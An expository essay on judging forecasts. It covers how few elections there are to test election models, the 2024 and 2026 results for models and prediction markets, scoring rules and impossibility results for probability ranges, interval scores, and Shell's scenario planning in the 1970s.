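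Counting correctly picked winners ignores how sure the forecaster was, so Grimmer and colleagues also compared probabilities. They imagined a series of elections in which the favourite's true chance was always 89 per cent, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89 per cent, and a rival always says something lower. The table shows how long it takes before the first forecaster is 95 per cent likely to have the better Brier score.

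| Rival always says | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28 |
| 65% | 72 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 75% | 204 |
| 80% | 492 |
| 85% | 2,588 |

The wait grows so fast because the rival scores better whenever the favourites' actual success rate is closer to the rival's forecast than to 89 per cent. Against a rival who says 50 per cent, the dividing line is 69.5 per cent, and the success rate seldom stays below that by chance for long. Against a rival who says 85 per cent, the line is 87 per cent, only two points below the true chance. Halving the gap between the two forecasters makes the wait about four times as long.

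Some of these waits matter less than they seem to. A reader who trusts the 85 per cent forecaster instead of the perfect one has an expected Brier score only 0.0016 worse, which is hardly enough to justify 2,588 years of checking. Large errors show up much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives 98 per cent to favourites who actually win 71 per cent of the time. Over ten elections, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least two of those favourites will lose. If 98 per cent were correct, that chance would be below 2 per cent. Ten elections would therefore probably be enough to expose the forecaster, but they would still take 40 years.

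### Why 50 states don't count as 50 tests

Presidential forecasters also predict every state, which seems to give them a much longer record. Grimmer and colleagues show why it adds so little. Let *N* be the number of states, *T* the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single correct-or-incorrect call, and ρ the correlation between calls in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

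σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*.

Adding states shrinks the left-hand term but does not change the right-hand one, which only more elections can reduce. If ρ is 0.2, 50 states in one election give as much information as about 4.6 independent results, and even a million counties could not give more than 5.

Grimmer and colleagues then simulated up to 4,000 years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which guaranteed that the model's own forecasts were the best possible. It took between 56 and 88 years of simulated elections to distinguish those forecasts from four others, including FiveThirtyEight's outdated 2016 forecast, using Brier scores for individual states. It took from 116 years to more than 4,000 using errors in the number of electoral votes.

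Past forecasts don't clearly show which method is more accurate, either. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts made weeks or months ahead from the state of the economy and the incumbent's performance missed the vote shares by an average of 1.0 percentage points, and forecasts that used polls up to the last day missed by an average of 0.9.

Grimmer and colleagues conclude that forecasters should claim less skill and admit more uncertainty. Their results weaken the reply to Recht but don't defeat it, because a presidential win probability can still be refuted in principle, though few people will live long enough to see it happen unless the forecaster is very overconfident. Commentators who avoid numbers are no better off, since they forecast the same few elections without any scores.

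### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Silver's model ended the 2024 campaign at 50–50, which scores 0.25. Prediction markets had put Trump 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models that autumn, and many commentators attributed the gap to young, male traders. Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested this explanation in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using trading data supplied by Kalshi, an American exchange. Kalshi's election traders were 86 per cent male, and half were under 30. But traders who made only one trade put 73 per cent of their money on Kamala Harris, and the most active traders, who accounted for most of the money, did not trade according to the politics of where they lived.

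Crane and Strumpf averaged each forecaster's Brier score over every day of the last month. The four markets without tight limits on trading scored between 0.166 and 0.185 for the national result, against 0.241 for Silver's model and 0.252 for those of FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist*. Crane and Strumpf call Kalshi's advantage decisive, but for the presidency it depends on one outcome counted about thirty times. A market that steadily gave Trump 58 per cent would score 0.18 because he won, but would have scored 0.34 if he had lost. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so any forecast that leaned towards him would have done well there.

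Kalshi's lead over FiveThirtyEight and *The Economist* in 19 Senate races is somewhat better evidence. In 24 House districts, where traders had staked little money, FiveThirtyEight's model did better, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241.

The favourites won in the November 2026 midterm elections. Democrats took the House of Representatives easily and won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). The final probabilities come from Morris (2026, *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*).

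| Forecaster | House | Senate | Brier score, House | Brier score, Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% | 0.002 | 0.03 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| *The Economist* | 92–93% | about 50% | 0.005–0.006 | 0.25 |

Morris, whose model is FiftyPlusOne, presented this as a win. But the lowest House forecast on Morris's list was 84 per cent, from Decision Desk HQ, and the result favours 98 over 84 by less than 1.2 to 1. For the Senate, it favours Silver's 82 per cent over *The Economist*'s coin flip by about 1.6 to 1. These ratios are small next to the 14 to 1 of 2016, because a result that everyone expects can't separate the forecasters by much. Individual races provide more evidence, though their errors are related too. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne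 was the most accurate forecaster*, reports that the newspaper's comparison also put FiftyPlusOne first.

The polls did worse than the forecasts. Stevenson compared the final polls of five organisations in the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report rated toss-ups. Their average errors ranged from 2.1 to 7.15 points, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. Democrats won all six races, a 1-in-64 result if each race had been an independent coin flip. The large errors ran in one direction, as in 2016, but this time the favoured party beat its polls, so forecasters did not have to explain a failure. On election morning, according to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris had expected 54 Democratic senators if the polls erred as in the previous two midterms and 50 if they erred as in recent presidential years, and both figures were too low.

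### A million settled questions

One way to get around the shortage of elections is to pool forecasts on many subjects. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University did this in a study published in *PNAS* in October 2026. They used 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, another prediction market. The forecasts spanned ten years and 12 subject areas, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time.

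The overall result hides errors in particular subjects. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. These errors can cancel out. Suppose traders give a 30 per cent chance to each of 1,000 events involving war, of which 200 happen, and to each of 1,000 events involving elections, of which 400 happen. Altogether 600 of the 2,000 events happen, which is 30 per cent, although the forecasts are ten points out in both subjects. Someone looking up the chance of a war should therefore suspect that the true probability is lower than the market price.

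The million forecasts aren't independent tests either, since one presidential election may settle many contracts. This makes the evidence weaker than the total suggests, though it matters less for a study of ten years and 12 subjects than for a study of one election.

The researchers became more careful between preprint and publication. In the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, they suggested that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". In the published abstract, they say only that pooled judgements contain meaningful information about real-world uncertainty, and that they don't provide certainty about individual events.

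### Calibrated but uninformative

Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are likelier, and Decker criticised the enthusiasm for the *PNAS* study on these grounds, calling calibration "kind of a dumb standard". NEWSru.co.il reports that prices in the study were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because traders got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This later improvement suggests that traders did know something about the particular events.

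Decker compared the Brier scores of prediction markets with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which also come from a market. On geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, a forecast of combat deaths from Uppsala University in Sweden. These results are better evidence than calibration that prices contain information, though Decker can't say how much people would have known without the markets.

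Crane and Strumpf credit financial incentives for the accuracy of markets, but Decker's results complicate that claim. Traders who win a bet tend to put much of the money into the kinds of market they already use, so a lucky election win by someone who also bets on New York's weather may send extra money into weather markets. Decker used these windfalls to test the effect of extra money and found that in the short run it changed neither prices nor accuracy. Larger markets may still attract better traders over time.

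Recht (2026), in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*, goes further than Decker and doubts that good scores of any kind show understanding. He describes a family of methods called defensive forecasting, in which a computer chooses each new probability to cancel the errors in its record so far. If events have happened more often than it forecast, it adjusts its next forecasts to close the gap. Its record then looks as if the outcomes had been drawn from its own probabilities. Recht argues that forecasters can do well on both calibration checks and proper scores this way, without any model of how the world works.

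A good proper score is still harder to achieve than calibration, because it also rewards discrimination. Distinguishing a close state like Wisconsin from a safe one like Wyoming takes information about both, and Recht's own recipe begins by gathering as much data as possible. A voter who only wants to know who is likely to win may not care whether the forecaster understands why. But a method that learns by correcting its errors needs many outcomes, and there are only 25 presidential elections in a century.

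## Forecasts given as a range, and why they are hard to score

The 2016 election forecasters each published a single probability, although they disagreed widely about how far to trust the polls. A forecaster who is unsure of the probability might prefer to say "between 50 and 70 per cent". This is an imprecise probability, a range or set of probabilities given instead of one number. The climate panel's guidance allows such ranges. Unlike "a real possibility", a range has stated limits, so readers don't have to guess what the forecaster meant. But a yes-or-no event either happens or doesn't, so its outcome can't show whether the range was right.

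### Why thin evidence might call for a range

The philosopher Elga rejects such ranges, but his *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives one of the best examples in their favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nobody has statistics on such bags, and the problem has no symmetry like that of a die. Probabilities of 18, 54 and 91 per cent that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems more honest.

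Elga quotes three scholars who have defended this reaction. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. The statistician Peter Walley thought probabilities should be imprecise when there is little information, and considered lack of information the most important source of imprecision. The philosopher James Joyce called ranges "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Their claim applies even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, who would know no more than we do about the stranger's bag.

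Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, illustrates the disagreement with two coins. You know that one is fair. All you know about the other is that its chance of landing heads is between 5 and 95 per cent. Someone who insists on single numbers can put the probability of heads at 50 per cent for both, by averaging over the possible chances for the mystery coin. Joyce objects that this treats the mystery coin as if you had some reason to rule out the other possibilities. He thinks your belief should cover everything from 5 to 95 per cent.

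A range can include probabilities that the forecaster has ruled out. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine finding a coin across the street from a factory that makes only two kinds of trick coin. One kind lands heads a quarter of the time and the other three-quarters. The natural belief is that the chance of heads is either 25 or 75 per cent, and nothing in between.

The width of a range can do useful work, as a medical study shows. Spiegelhalter and colleagues asked three heart specialists for nearly 1,000 probabilities about the symptoms of newborn babies with heart disease, and let them answer in ranges. For example, the specialists thought that 30 to 40 per cent of babies with one condition would be grunting. The researchers assumed that the true frequency had about a two-in-three chance of lying in that range. This made the specialists' opinion worth as much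 as

0.35 × 0.65 / 0.05² = 91

earlier cases, about 32 of them with grunting. In the following year, 7 of 19 such babies grunted, which moved the estimate only from 35.2 to 35.5 per cent. If the specialists had said 10 to 60 per cent, their opinion would have been worth fewer than four cases, and a single grunting baby would have moved the estimate from 35 to 49 per cent. The width therefore determined how fast the estimate should change with new evidence. When the researchers scored the specialists, however, they used only the midpoints.

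### Two bets that guarantee a gain

Elga objects that people who hold ranges have no good rule for acting on them. Suppose someone's probability of rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 per cent. Elga describes two bets to them, then offers the bets one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. The table shows the average gain from each bet at three probabilities in the range.

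| Chance of rain | Bet A | Bet B | Both bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5.00 | +$10.00 | +$5 |

People with a single probability always want at least one of the bets, because A is favourable if the probability is below 60 per cent and B is favourable if it is above 40. For the person with the range, each bet is good at one end and bad at the other, so it seems reasonable to accept or refuse either one. But then this person may refuse both and give up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee, which Elga considers irrational.

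He adds that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range. For a range of 50 to 70 per cent, for example, the first bet loses $35 if it rains and wins $65 if it doesn't, while the second wins $45 if it rains and loses $55 if it doesn't. The first is favourable if the chance of rain is below 65 per cent, and the second if it is above 55 per cent. Taking both guarantees a $10 profit.

Levi accepted that someone might refuse both bets, and saw no obligation to use the same probability in both decisions. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at certain odds, and replied that "cowards may be rational". Elga admits he has no further argument against people who hold this view, and can only ask them to picture someone who cares only about money turning down both bets.

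Other philosophers have defended ranges without accepting the loss. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga did not establish his case. One possible rule is to treat the two bets as a package, so that someone who has refused A takes B, knowing that refusing both would be worse than taking both. The drawback is that the choice about B depends on an earlier refusal, which has no bearing on the weather.

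Another rule is to bet according to the middle of the range, here 45 per cent. This avoids the loss, but Elga thinks it defeats the purpose of having a range. The rule values a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, yet evidence too thin to support an exact probability also seems too thin to support an exact price.

A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, agrees with Elga. It sets aside the argument that nobody who wants to help everyone impartially has good grounds for preferring one action to another, because that argument relies on ranges.

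A range causes trouble for an official only when the threshold for acting falls inside it. If a mission is worth attempting at any chance above 45 per cent, "50 to 70 per cent" leads to the same decision as "60 per cent". If the threshold is 60 per cent, the official has to decide how to use the range without guidance from the forecaster.

### What score should "50 to 70 per cent" get?

The simplest way to score a range of 50 to 70 per cent is to average the Brier scores of its two ends. If the event happens, 50 per cent scores 0.25 and 70 per cent scores 0.09, for an average of 0.17. If it doesn't, they score 0.25 and 0.49, for an average of 0.37. A plain forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 or 0.36, which is better in both cases because lower scores are better.

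For any range that extends a distance *h* on each side of its midpoint, the average score of the two ends is worse than the midpoint's score by *h*², whatever the outcome. Here *h* is 0.1, so the difference is 0.01. Under this system, nobody who wants a good score would give a range. Other obvious systems have faults too.

| How to score "50 to 70 per cent" | Event happens | Event does not | What goes wrong |
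|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two ends | 0.17 | 0.37 | "60 per cent" is better either way |
| Use the worst number in the range | 0.25 | 0.49 | "50 per cent" is never worse |
| Use the midpoint | 0.16 | 0.36 | The score is the same as for "60 per cent" |
| Use the best number in the range | 0.09 | 0.25 | People with one number in mind do better by giving a range |

The last system has the same flaw as letting a forecaster say "likely" and choose its meaning afterwards. A forecaster who believes 60 per cent expects a score of 0.24 for saying so but 0.154 for saying "50 to 70", where lower is better. Saying "0 to 100 per cent" would earn a perfect score of 0 every time.

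A short argument shows that no cleverer system can work, as long as single numbers get their usual Brier scores. Let the range earn a loss of *a* if the event happens and *b* if it doesn't. People who believe a single number *q* expect a loss of *q*(1 − *q*) if they report it. None of them should prefer to report the range, so

*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* ≥ *q*(1 − *q*) for every *q* from 0 to 1.

Now consider the person whose belief is *q* = √*b* / (√*a* + √*b*). Putting this into the inequality gives

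√(*ab*) ≥ √(*ab*) / (√*a* + √*b*)²,

which holds only if √*a* + √*b* is at least 1. (If *a* or *b* is zero, the original inequality leads to the same condition.)

So the square roots must sum to at least 1, and this makes the range pointless, because some single number always scores at least as well whether or not the event happens. Take *p* = 1 − √*a*. If the event happens, its Brier score is (1 − *p*)² = *a*, the same as the range's. If the event doesn't happen, its score is (1 − √*a*)², which is at most *b* because √*b* is at least 1 − √*a*. (If *a* is greater than 1, a forecast of zero does better than the range if the event happens and no worse if it doesn't.)

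The system in the table that scores a range by its best number gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so people have an incentive to give ranges they don't believe in. The system that averages the scores of its two ends gives 0.41 + 0.61 = 1.02, which removes that incentive. But a precise forecast of 58.8 per cent then scores the same as the range if the event happens (0.17) and better if it doesn't (0.35 against 0.37).

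### The published impossibility results

Several published proofs reach the same conclusion without assuming the Brier score. They use the idea of a strictly proper score, under which a forecaster's only best choice is to report honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011; journal version 2012) shows that no strictly proper score exists for forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability, if the score must be a single real number that changes smoothly with the forecast.

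Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler extended this proof to a debate about what people ought to believe. They showed that six conditions can't all hold:

- A belief can be any set of numbers between 0 and 1, including a range.
- A non-negative number measures how inaccurate a belief is.
- That number depends only on the belief and on whether the thing believed is true.
- Similar ranges are similarly inaccurate.
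- If a belief is rational from someone's point of view, so is any belief that is at least as accurate whatever the truth.
- From a rational person's point of view, only their own belief is rational.

"Rational" here refers only to accuracy. Allowing infinite scores doesn't help at all, and dropping the smoothness condition doesn't help much, since the measure would then have to jump almost everywhere.

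Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken the last condition, so that people must find their own belief rational but may find other beliefs rational too. This allows scores for ranges, but only limited ones. They add some common-sense requirements, such as that widening a range with numbers further from the truth can't make it more accurate, and prove that the score for any range must then equal the score for one particular number inside it. Midpoint scoring, for example, gives "0 to 100 per cent" the same score as "50 per cent".

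This doesn't trouble them, because they think ranges express the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy. In their example, Alison is a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur had mutton-chop whiskers. Bill believes the same thing because he thinks every nineteenth-century president had them. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, although Alison's evidence is far better.

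Schoenfield has a particularly simple proof. She scores accuracy from 0 to 1 and sets three conditions. First, scores for single probabilities must be sensible and continuous, with 1 for certainty in the truth and 0 for certainty in a falsehood. Second, scores for ranges must also lie between 0 and 1. Third, if another belief scores higher than a coherent one in one outcome, it must score lower in the other, whether the coherent belief is a number or a range.

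Suppose a range scores 0.7 if a coin lands heads. Some single probability of heads also scores 0.7 in that case, because the score for heads moves continuously from 0 to 1 as the probability rises from 0 to 100 per cent. If that probability and the range scored differently for tails, one would be better for tails and equal for heads, which the third condition forbids. So they are equally accurate whichever way the coin lands.

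Defenders of ranges can reply that the accuracy of a range shouldn't be measured by a single number. Schoenfield has a second proof that allows for this. It covers ranges centred on 50 per cent, such as 5 to 95 for the mystery coin, and assumes that accuracy depends only on how confident someone is in each outcome and which one occurs. Such a range and a plain 50 per cent both treat heads and tails alike, so if the range were more accurate than 50 per cent when the coin landed heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin landed tails. The range would then be more accurate either way, which the third condition again forbids.

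She concludes that if thin evidence requires a range, the reason can't be that ranges are more accurate. She doesn't claim that everyone must have a number for everything, and she finds it implausible that the evidence on a candidate's chances could require a figure like 0.63451. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* is slightly more favorable to ranges, since it finds that some measures of accuracy support them when combined with certain decision rules.

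If a range is exactly as accurate as some number, a person loses no accuracy by switching between them at whim. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield regard this as a flaw in the standard approach. On their alternative, it is always irrational to move from a number to a range without new evidence, but it can be rational to settle on a number within a range.

### Scores that depend on how people use the range

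Most solutions to this problem take into account the person who will act on the forecast. The party hosts, for example, should pay £100 for a marquee if the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. If the forecaster says 5 to 13 per cent, cautious hosts will plan for 13 and hire the marquee, while hosts who use the average, 9 per cent, won't. A forecaster who doesn't know how the hosts will use the range can't tell whether it amounts to advice to hire the marquee.

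*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) describes earlier attempts to build such a rule into the score. Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson assumed a cautious user, who judges every option by its worst expected result. Under their score, no report does better than a forecaster's honest range, but another may do equally well. They also found that good scores and good calibration go together for single numbers but not always for ranges. Jason Konek's scores use a mixture of the best and worst expected results, weighted by how optimistic the person is. Konek has argued that imprecise forecasts, by their nature, have no equivalent to the Brier score.

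Singh and colleagues first prove their own impossibility result. They call a score proper if, under every probability in the range, the honest range has an expected score at least as good as any other report. The only scores that meet this definition give every forecast the same mark. They then let the users tell the forecaster how they will combine the probabilities in the range, and the forecaster receives a share of whatever the users gain. Honesty is then one of the best choices, but not the only one. If the forecaster knows that the hosts will average the two ends, "9 per cent" leads to the same decision as "5 to 13 per cent" and earns the same payment.

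Their solution is to keep the exact scoring rule secret. The users announce only a set of possible rules and the odds of each, then draw one after they receive the forecast. Suppose they will pick a point in the range at random, with every point equally likely, and give it a Brier score. A forecaster who believes 50 to 70 per cent, and who judges each draw by the matching point in that belief, expects the best score from reporting exactly that range. Reporting 60 per cent instead worsens the expected score by an average of 0.2²/12, or 0.0033.

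This works only if forecasters judge each draw that way. Averaged over all the draws, the range of 50 to 70 per cent scores 0.163 if the event happens and 0.363 if it doesn't, while a plain 60 per cent scores 0.16 and 0.36. After enough questions, a rival who always gave the midpoint would probably have the better total, so a forecaster who cares only about that total should still drop the range. The proof also assumes that users have enough options for their choice to reveal the probability behind it. Hosts who can only choose whether to hire a marquee will act the same way on many different ranges.

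### Why "0 to 100 per cent" is always calibrated

Calibration extends more easily to ranges. Höltgen proposes adding up the lower ends of all the forecasts, and separately the upper ends. The forecasts pass if the number of events that happen is between the two totals. Someone who says "50 to 70 per cent" about each of ten events passes if five, six or seven of them happen.

Someone who says "0 to 100 per cent" about each of ten events can never fail this test, as Höltgen himself points out, because any number of them from zero to ten counts as a pass. If the events are independent and each has a 60 per cent chance, a forecaster who says "50 to 70 per cent" will fail about one time in three through luck alone. A forecaster judged only by this test would therefore do best to give the widest range possible.

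Ranges that pass the test can still help people plan. If a charity must pay £1,000 for each of 100 possible events that happens, and forecasts of 50 to 70 per cent for those events pass, the bill will be between £50,000 and £70,000. A cautious treasurer can set aside £70,000. Forecasts of 0 to 100 per cent wouldn't help, because the treasurer already knows the bill will be between nothing and £100,000.

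### Ranges for quantities

The difficulty disappears when the range covers a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, because the outcome then falls inside the range or a measurable distance outside it. The standard measure is the interval score. The forecaster first agrees how often the outcome should fall outside the range, a share written α. Milanesi, Capelletti and colleagues (2026), in *An Interval–Score ROC Curve for Assessment, Calibration and Ensembling of Probabilistic Forecasts*, write the score in a form equivalent to

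interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range,

and lower is better. For ranges that should contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time, α is 0.2, so each point by which the outcome misses costs 10. The table scores three forecasts of inflation, all meant as 80 per cent ranges.

| Forecast | Width | Inflation is 2.8% | Inflation is 3.1% | Inflation is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
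| 2.5 to 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| 2 to 4% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0 to 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The widest forecast contains the outcome in every case but still scores badly in the first two. The narrowest scores best if it contains the outcome or misses by a little, and very badly if it misses by a lot.

Forecasters also get the best expected score by giving their honest 80 per cent range. Raising the top of the range slightly adds that amount to the width, but it cuts the penalty by ten times as much if inflation turns out higher still. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score until the forecaster sees only a 10 per cent chance of a higher outcome. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves a 10 per cent chance on each side.

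The Princeton Election Consortium forecast in 2016 that Clinton would lead by 4.0 points, plus or minus 0.6. If the 0.6 was a standard error, the 95 per cent range ran from about 2.8 to 5.2. The score is the width of that range plus a penalty of 40 for each point by which the result falls outside it. Clinton's actual lead was 2.1 points, so the forecast scores about 31. A forecast with the same central estimate but a standard error of 3.5 points would have scored 13.7, all of it from the width of the range.

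Milanesi and colleagues point out that a single total score may not show why a forecaster did badly. They suggest plotting average width against average miss as a forecaster's ranges go from wide to narrow. The curve shows how much accuracy the forecaster loses for each gain in precision. On average, nobody can beat the curve of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

### How much width people will accept

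The value of α sets the penalty for a miss relative to width, but listeners may weigh the two differently. The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster found that people may prefer a narrow miss to a wide hit. If inflation turns out to be 3.1 per cent, they might think "2.5 to 3" a better forecast than "0 to 10", although only the wide range contains the true figure. The narrow range also gets the better interval score, 1.5 against 10, so the preference can be sensible. But it also gives forecasters who want to please an audience a reason to publish ranges that are too narrow.

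The same question arises for software that sorts things into categories when it can give more than one answer, such as "car or lorry". Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, argue that the right balance between precision and correctness depends on the user and the task, so it should come from the user. In their method, a correct single answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a pair that includes the right answer earns between 0.5 and 1.

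One way to find how much a user values a pair of answers that includes the right one is to show the user two sets of results and ask which is better. One program might give single answers and be right 80 per cent of the time. A more cautious one might give a correct single answer 65 per cent of the time and a pair that includes the right answer 20 per cent of the time. If a correct single answer is worth 1, the two programs are equally good when such a pair is worth 0.75, so a user who prefers the cautious program values the pair at more than 0.75. A few such questions narrow the value down.

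Lopes de Souza and colleagues assume that users always prefer an answer that includes the truth to one that doesn't. This seems reasonable for categories, where "lorry" is wrong if the object is a car. Yaniv and Foster's finding suggests it isn't safe for quantities, where an answer can be nearly right.

### Giving a number as well

Forecasters can sometimes turn a range of probabilities into a range for a proportion by forecasting a group of cases. The forecast "between 30 and 40 per cent of these babies will be grunting" can be checked against records, and the following year's figure was 37 per cent. Spiegelhalter and colleagues also found that only 11 of 21 babies with non-urgent heart disease arrived with a heart murmur as their main problem, though the specialists had been certain that all of them would. This kind of check is rough for small groups, because a good range can miss by chance.

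For a single event, a forecaster can publish a best estimate for scoring, along with a range to show how firm it is. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, treats the estimate and the range as two aspects of the same belief, and reports evidence that using both can make a group's combined forecast more accurate. The combined forecast is one number, so it can have a Brier score even though the individual ranges can't.

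This doesn't answer Levi, Walley and Joyce, who would say that for some questions the evidence doesn't support a best estimate at all. How easily a range can be scored also depends on the question, as two of Elga's examples show. The price of copper in twenty years is a quantity, so a forecaster can give a range for it now and get an interval score once the price is known. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is a single yes-or-no event, and there is no group of similar centuries in which to count how often one happens.

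## Scenario planning and the case for giving no probability

Some planners think they know too little to give even a wide range of probabilities. Instead, they write several detailed accounts of how the future might turn out, usually without saying how likely each one is, and managers check how their plans would fare in each. This practice, scenario planning, grew out of nuclear strategy. According to *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank the US Air Force had founded, first tried to calculate the best strategy. The strategy their model produced was to overwhelm Soviet air defences with ageing bombers that carried no bombs. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, proposed learning from invented case histories instead, since there were no real ones.

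### Shell's scenarios, 1971 to 1973

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought the method into business. Pierre Wack, who ran its scenario work from 1971 to 1981, described the early exercises in *Scenarios* (1985). Shell had been planning from a single six-year forecast in which existing trends continued. But longer-range studies suggested that buyers would soon be competing for scarce oil and that prices could jump.

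Wack's team wrote four scenarios. One assumed that existing trends would continue, and the others featured higher taxes in oil-producing countries, low economic growth, or a shift to coal and nuclear power. Top managers found nothing in them to act on. Wack decided that the scenarios listed uncertainties without explaining what drove them.

The team then worked out what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would start shrinking in the second half of the 1970s, so it would gain more from raising prices than from pumping faster. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money. In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios.

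| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| A1 | Oil supplies are disrupted in 1975, and private companies deal with the shortage |
| A2 | The same disruption, but governments step in |
| A3 | The same disruption, but nobody solves it, and an energy crisis follows |
| B1 | Ten years of low economic growth keep demand within supply |
| B2 | Producers and consumers cooperate, and the world muddles through |
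| B3 | "Three miracles": huge oil finds, producers willing to sell it all, and no wars or accidents |

The team wrote the B scenarios to undermine the common belief at Shell that there would always be enough oil. For B3, Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil region, but only a very small chance of finding them in every region. If there were four regions and the finds were independent, that chance would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent.

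Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the A scenarios, with B2 as a check. Some months later, no more than a third of its critical decision centres were actively preparing for a disruption. The team therefore treated the disruption as certain in 1973, before the Arab oil embargo began that October. It still did not know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how governments and companies would react. It added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

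The planners deserve credit for foreseeing a disruption and for working out why producers would hold back oil, though they dated it two years too late. It is harder to credit them with improving Shell's decisions. Wack was describing his own work 12 years later, and nobody knows what Shell would have done without it. By his account, the embargo convinced the managers who still had doubts. Shell also made some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s that its scenarios might have helped it avoid, according to strategy+business.

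Shell's planners did make some judgments of likelihood. Wack called the A scenarios the most likely and used the 30 per cent estimates to discredit B3. He wrote of the disruption that "we knew it would happen", a categorical forecast without a date. Shell's success is therefore better evidence for studying what oil producers wanted than for withholding probabilities.

### Uncertainty that nobody can calculate

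The argument for withholding odds goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Bursting bottles are a risk for a champagne maker, who knows from experience roughly what share will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody has a comparable record, such as whether a new kind of business will succeed. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937 about the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He wrote that "we simply do not know" such things and have no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

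Forecasting tournaments have since weakened the broadest version of this claim. Every question in them was about an event that would happen at most once. Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019) points out that the best forecasters were still well calibrated across hundreds of such events. But these were mostly short-range forecasts. Scoblic and Tetlock concede that for events three to five years away, even the best forecasters become increasingly hard to tell from people guessing at random. Keynes's question about the price of copper looked much further ahead, and so did some of Shell's decisions, since a new oil facility typically took 15 years to pay for itself.

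The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived the argument in their book *Radical Uncertainty*. Recht explains their idea of a "reference narrative", a story of how people realistically expect things to go. J. P. Morgan's is that the bank will continue to grow profitably. Risk is whatever threatens the story, so it means different things to different people. A fall in the price of oil is a risk for Shell but good news for an airline.

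Recht thinks stories have two advantages over numbers. People who plan around a story can change it when something unexpected happens, while modellers may only insist that their probabilities had allowed for it. He also thinks planners have to imagine an event before they can give it a probability.

In a 1996 book, Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, gave an example of this that Harford (2026) retells in *The problem with P(doom)*. A large mainframe maker had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about what form that power would take in the 1980s and 1990s. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of the total would not have shown the company that customers might want laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes.

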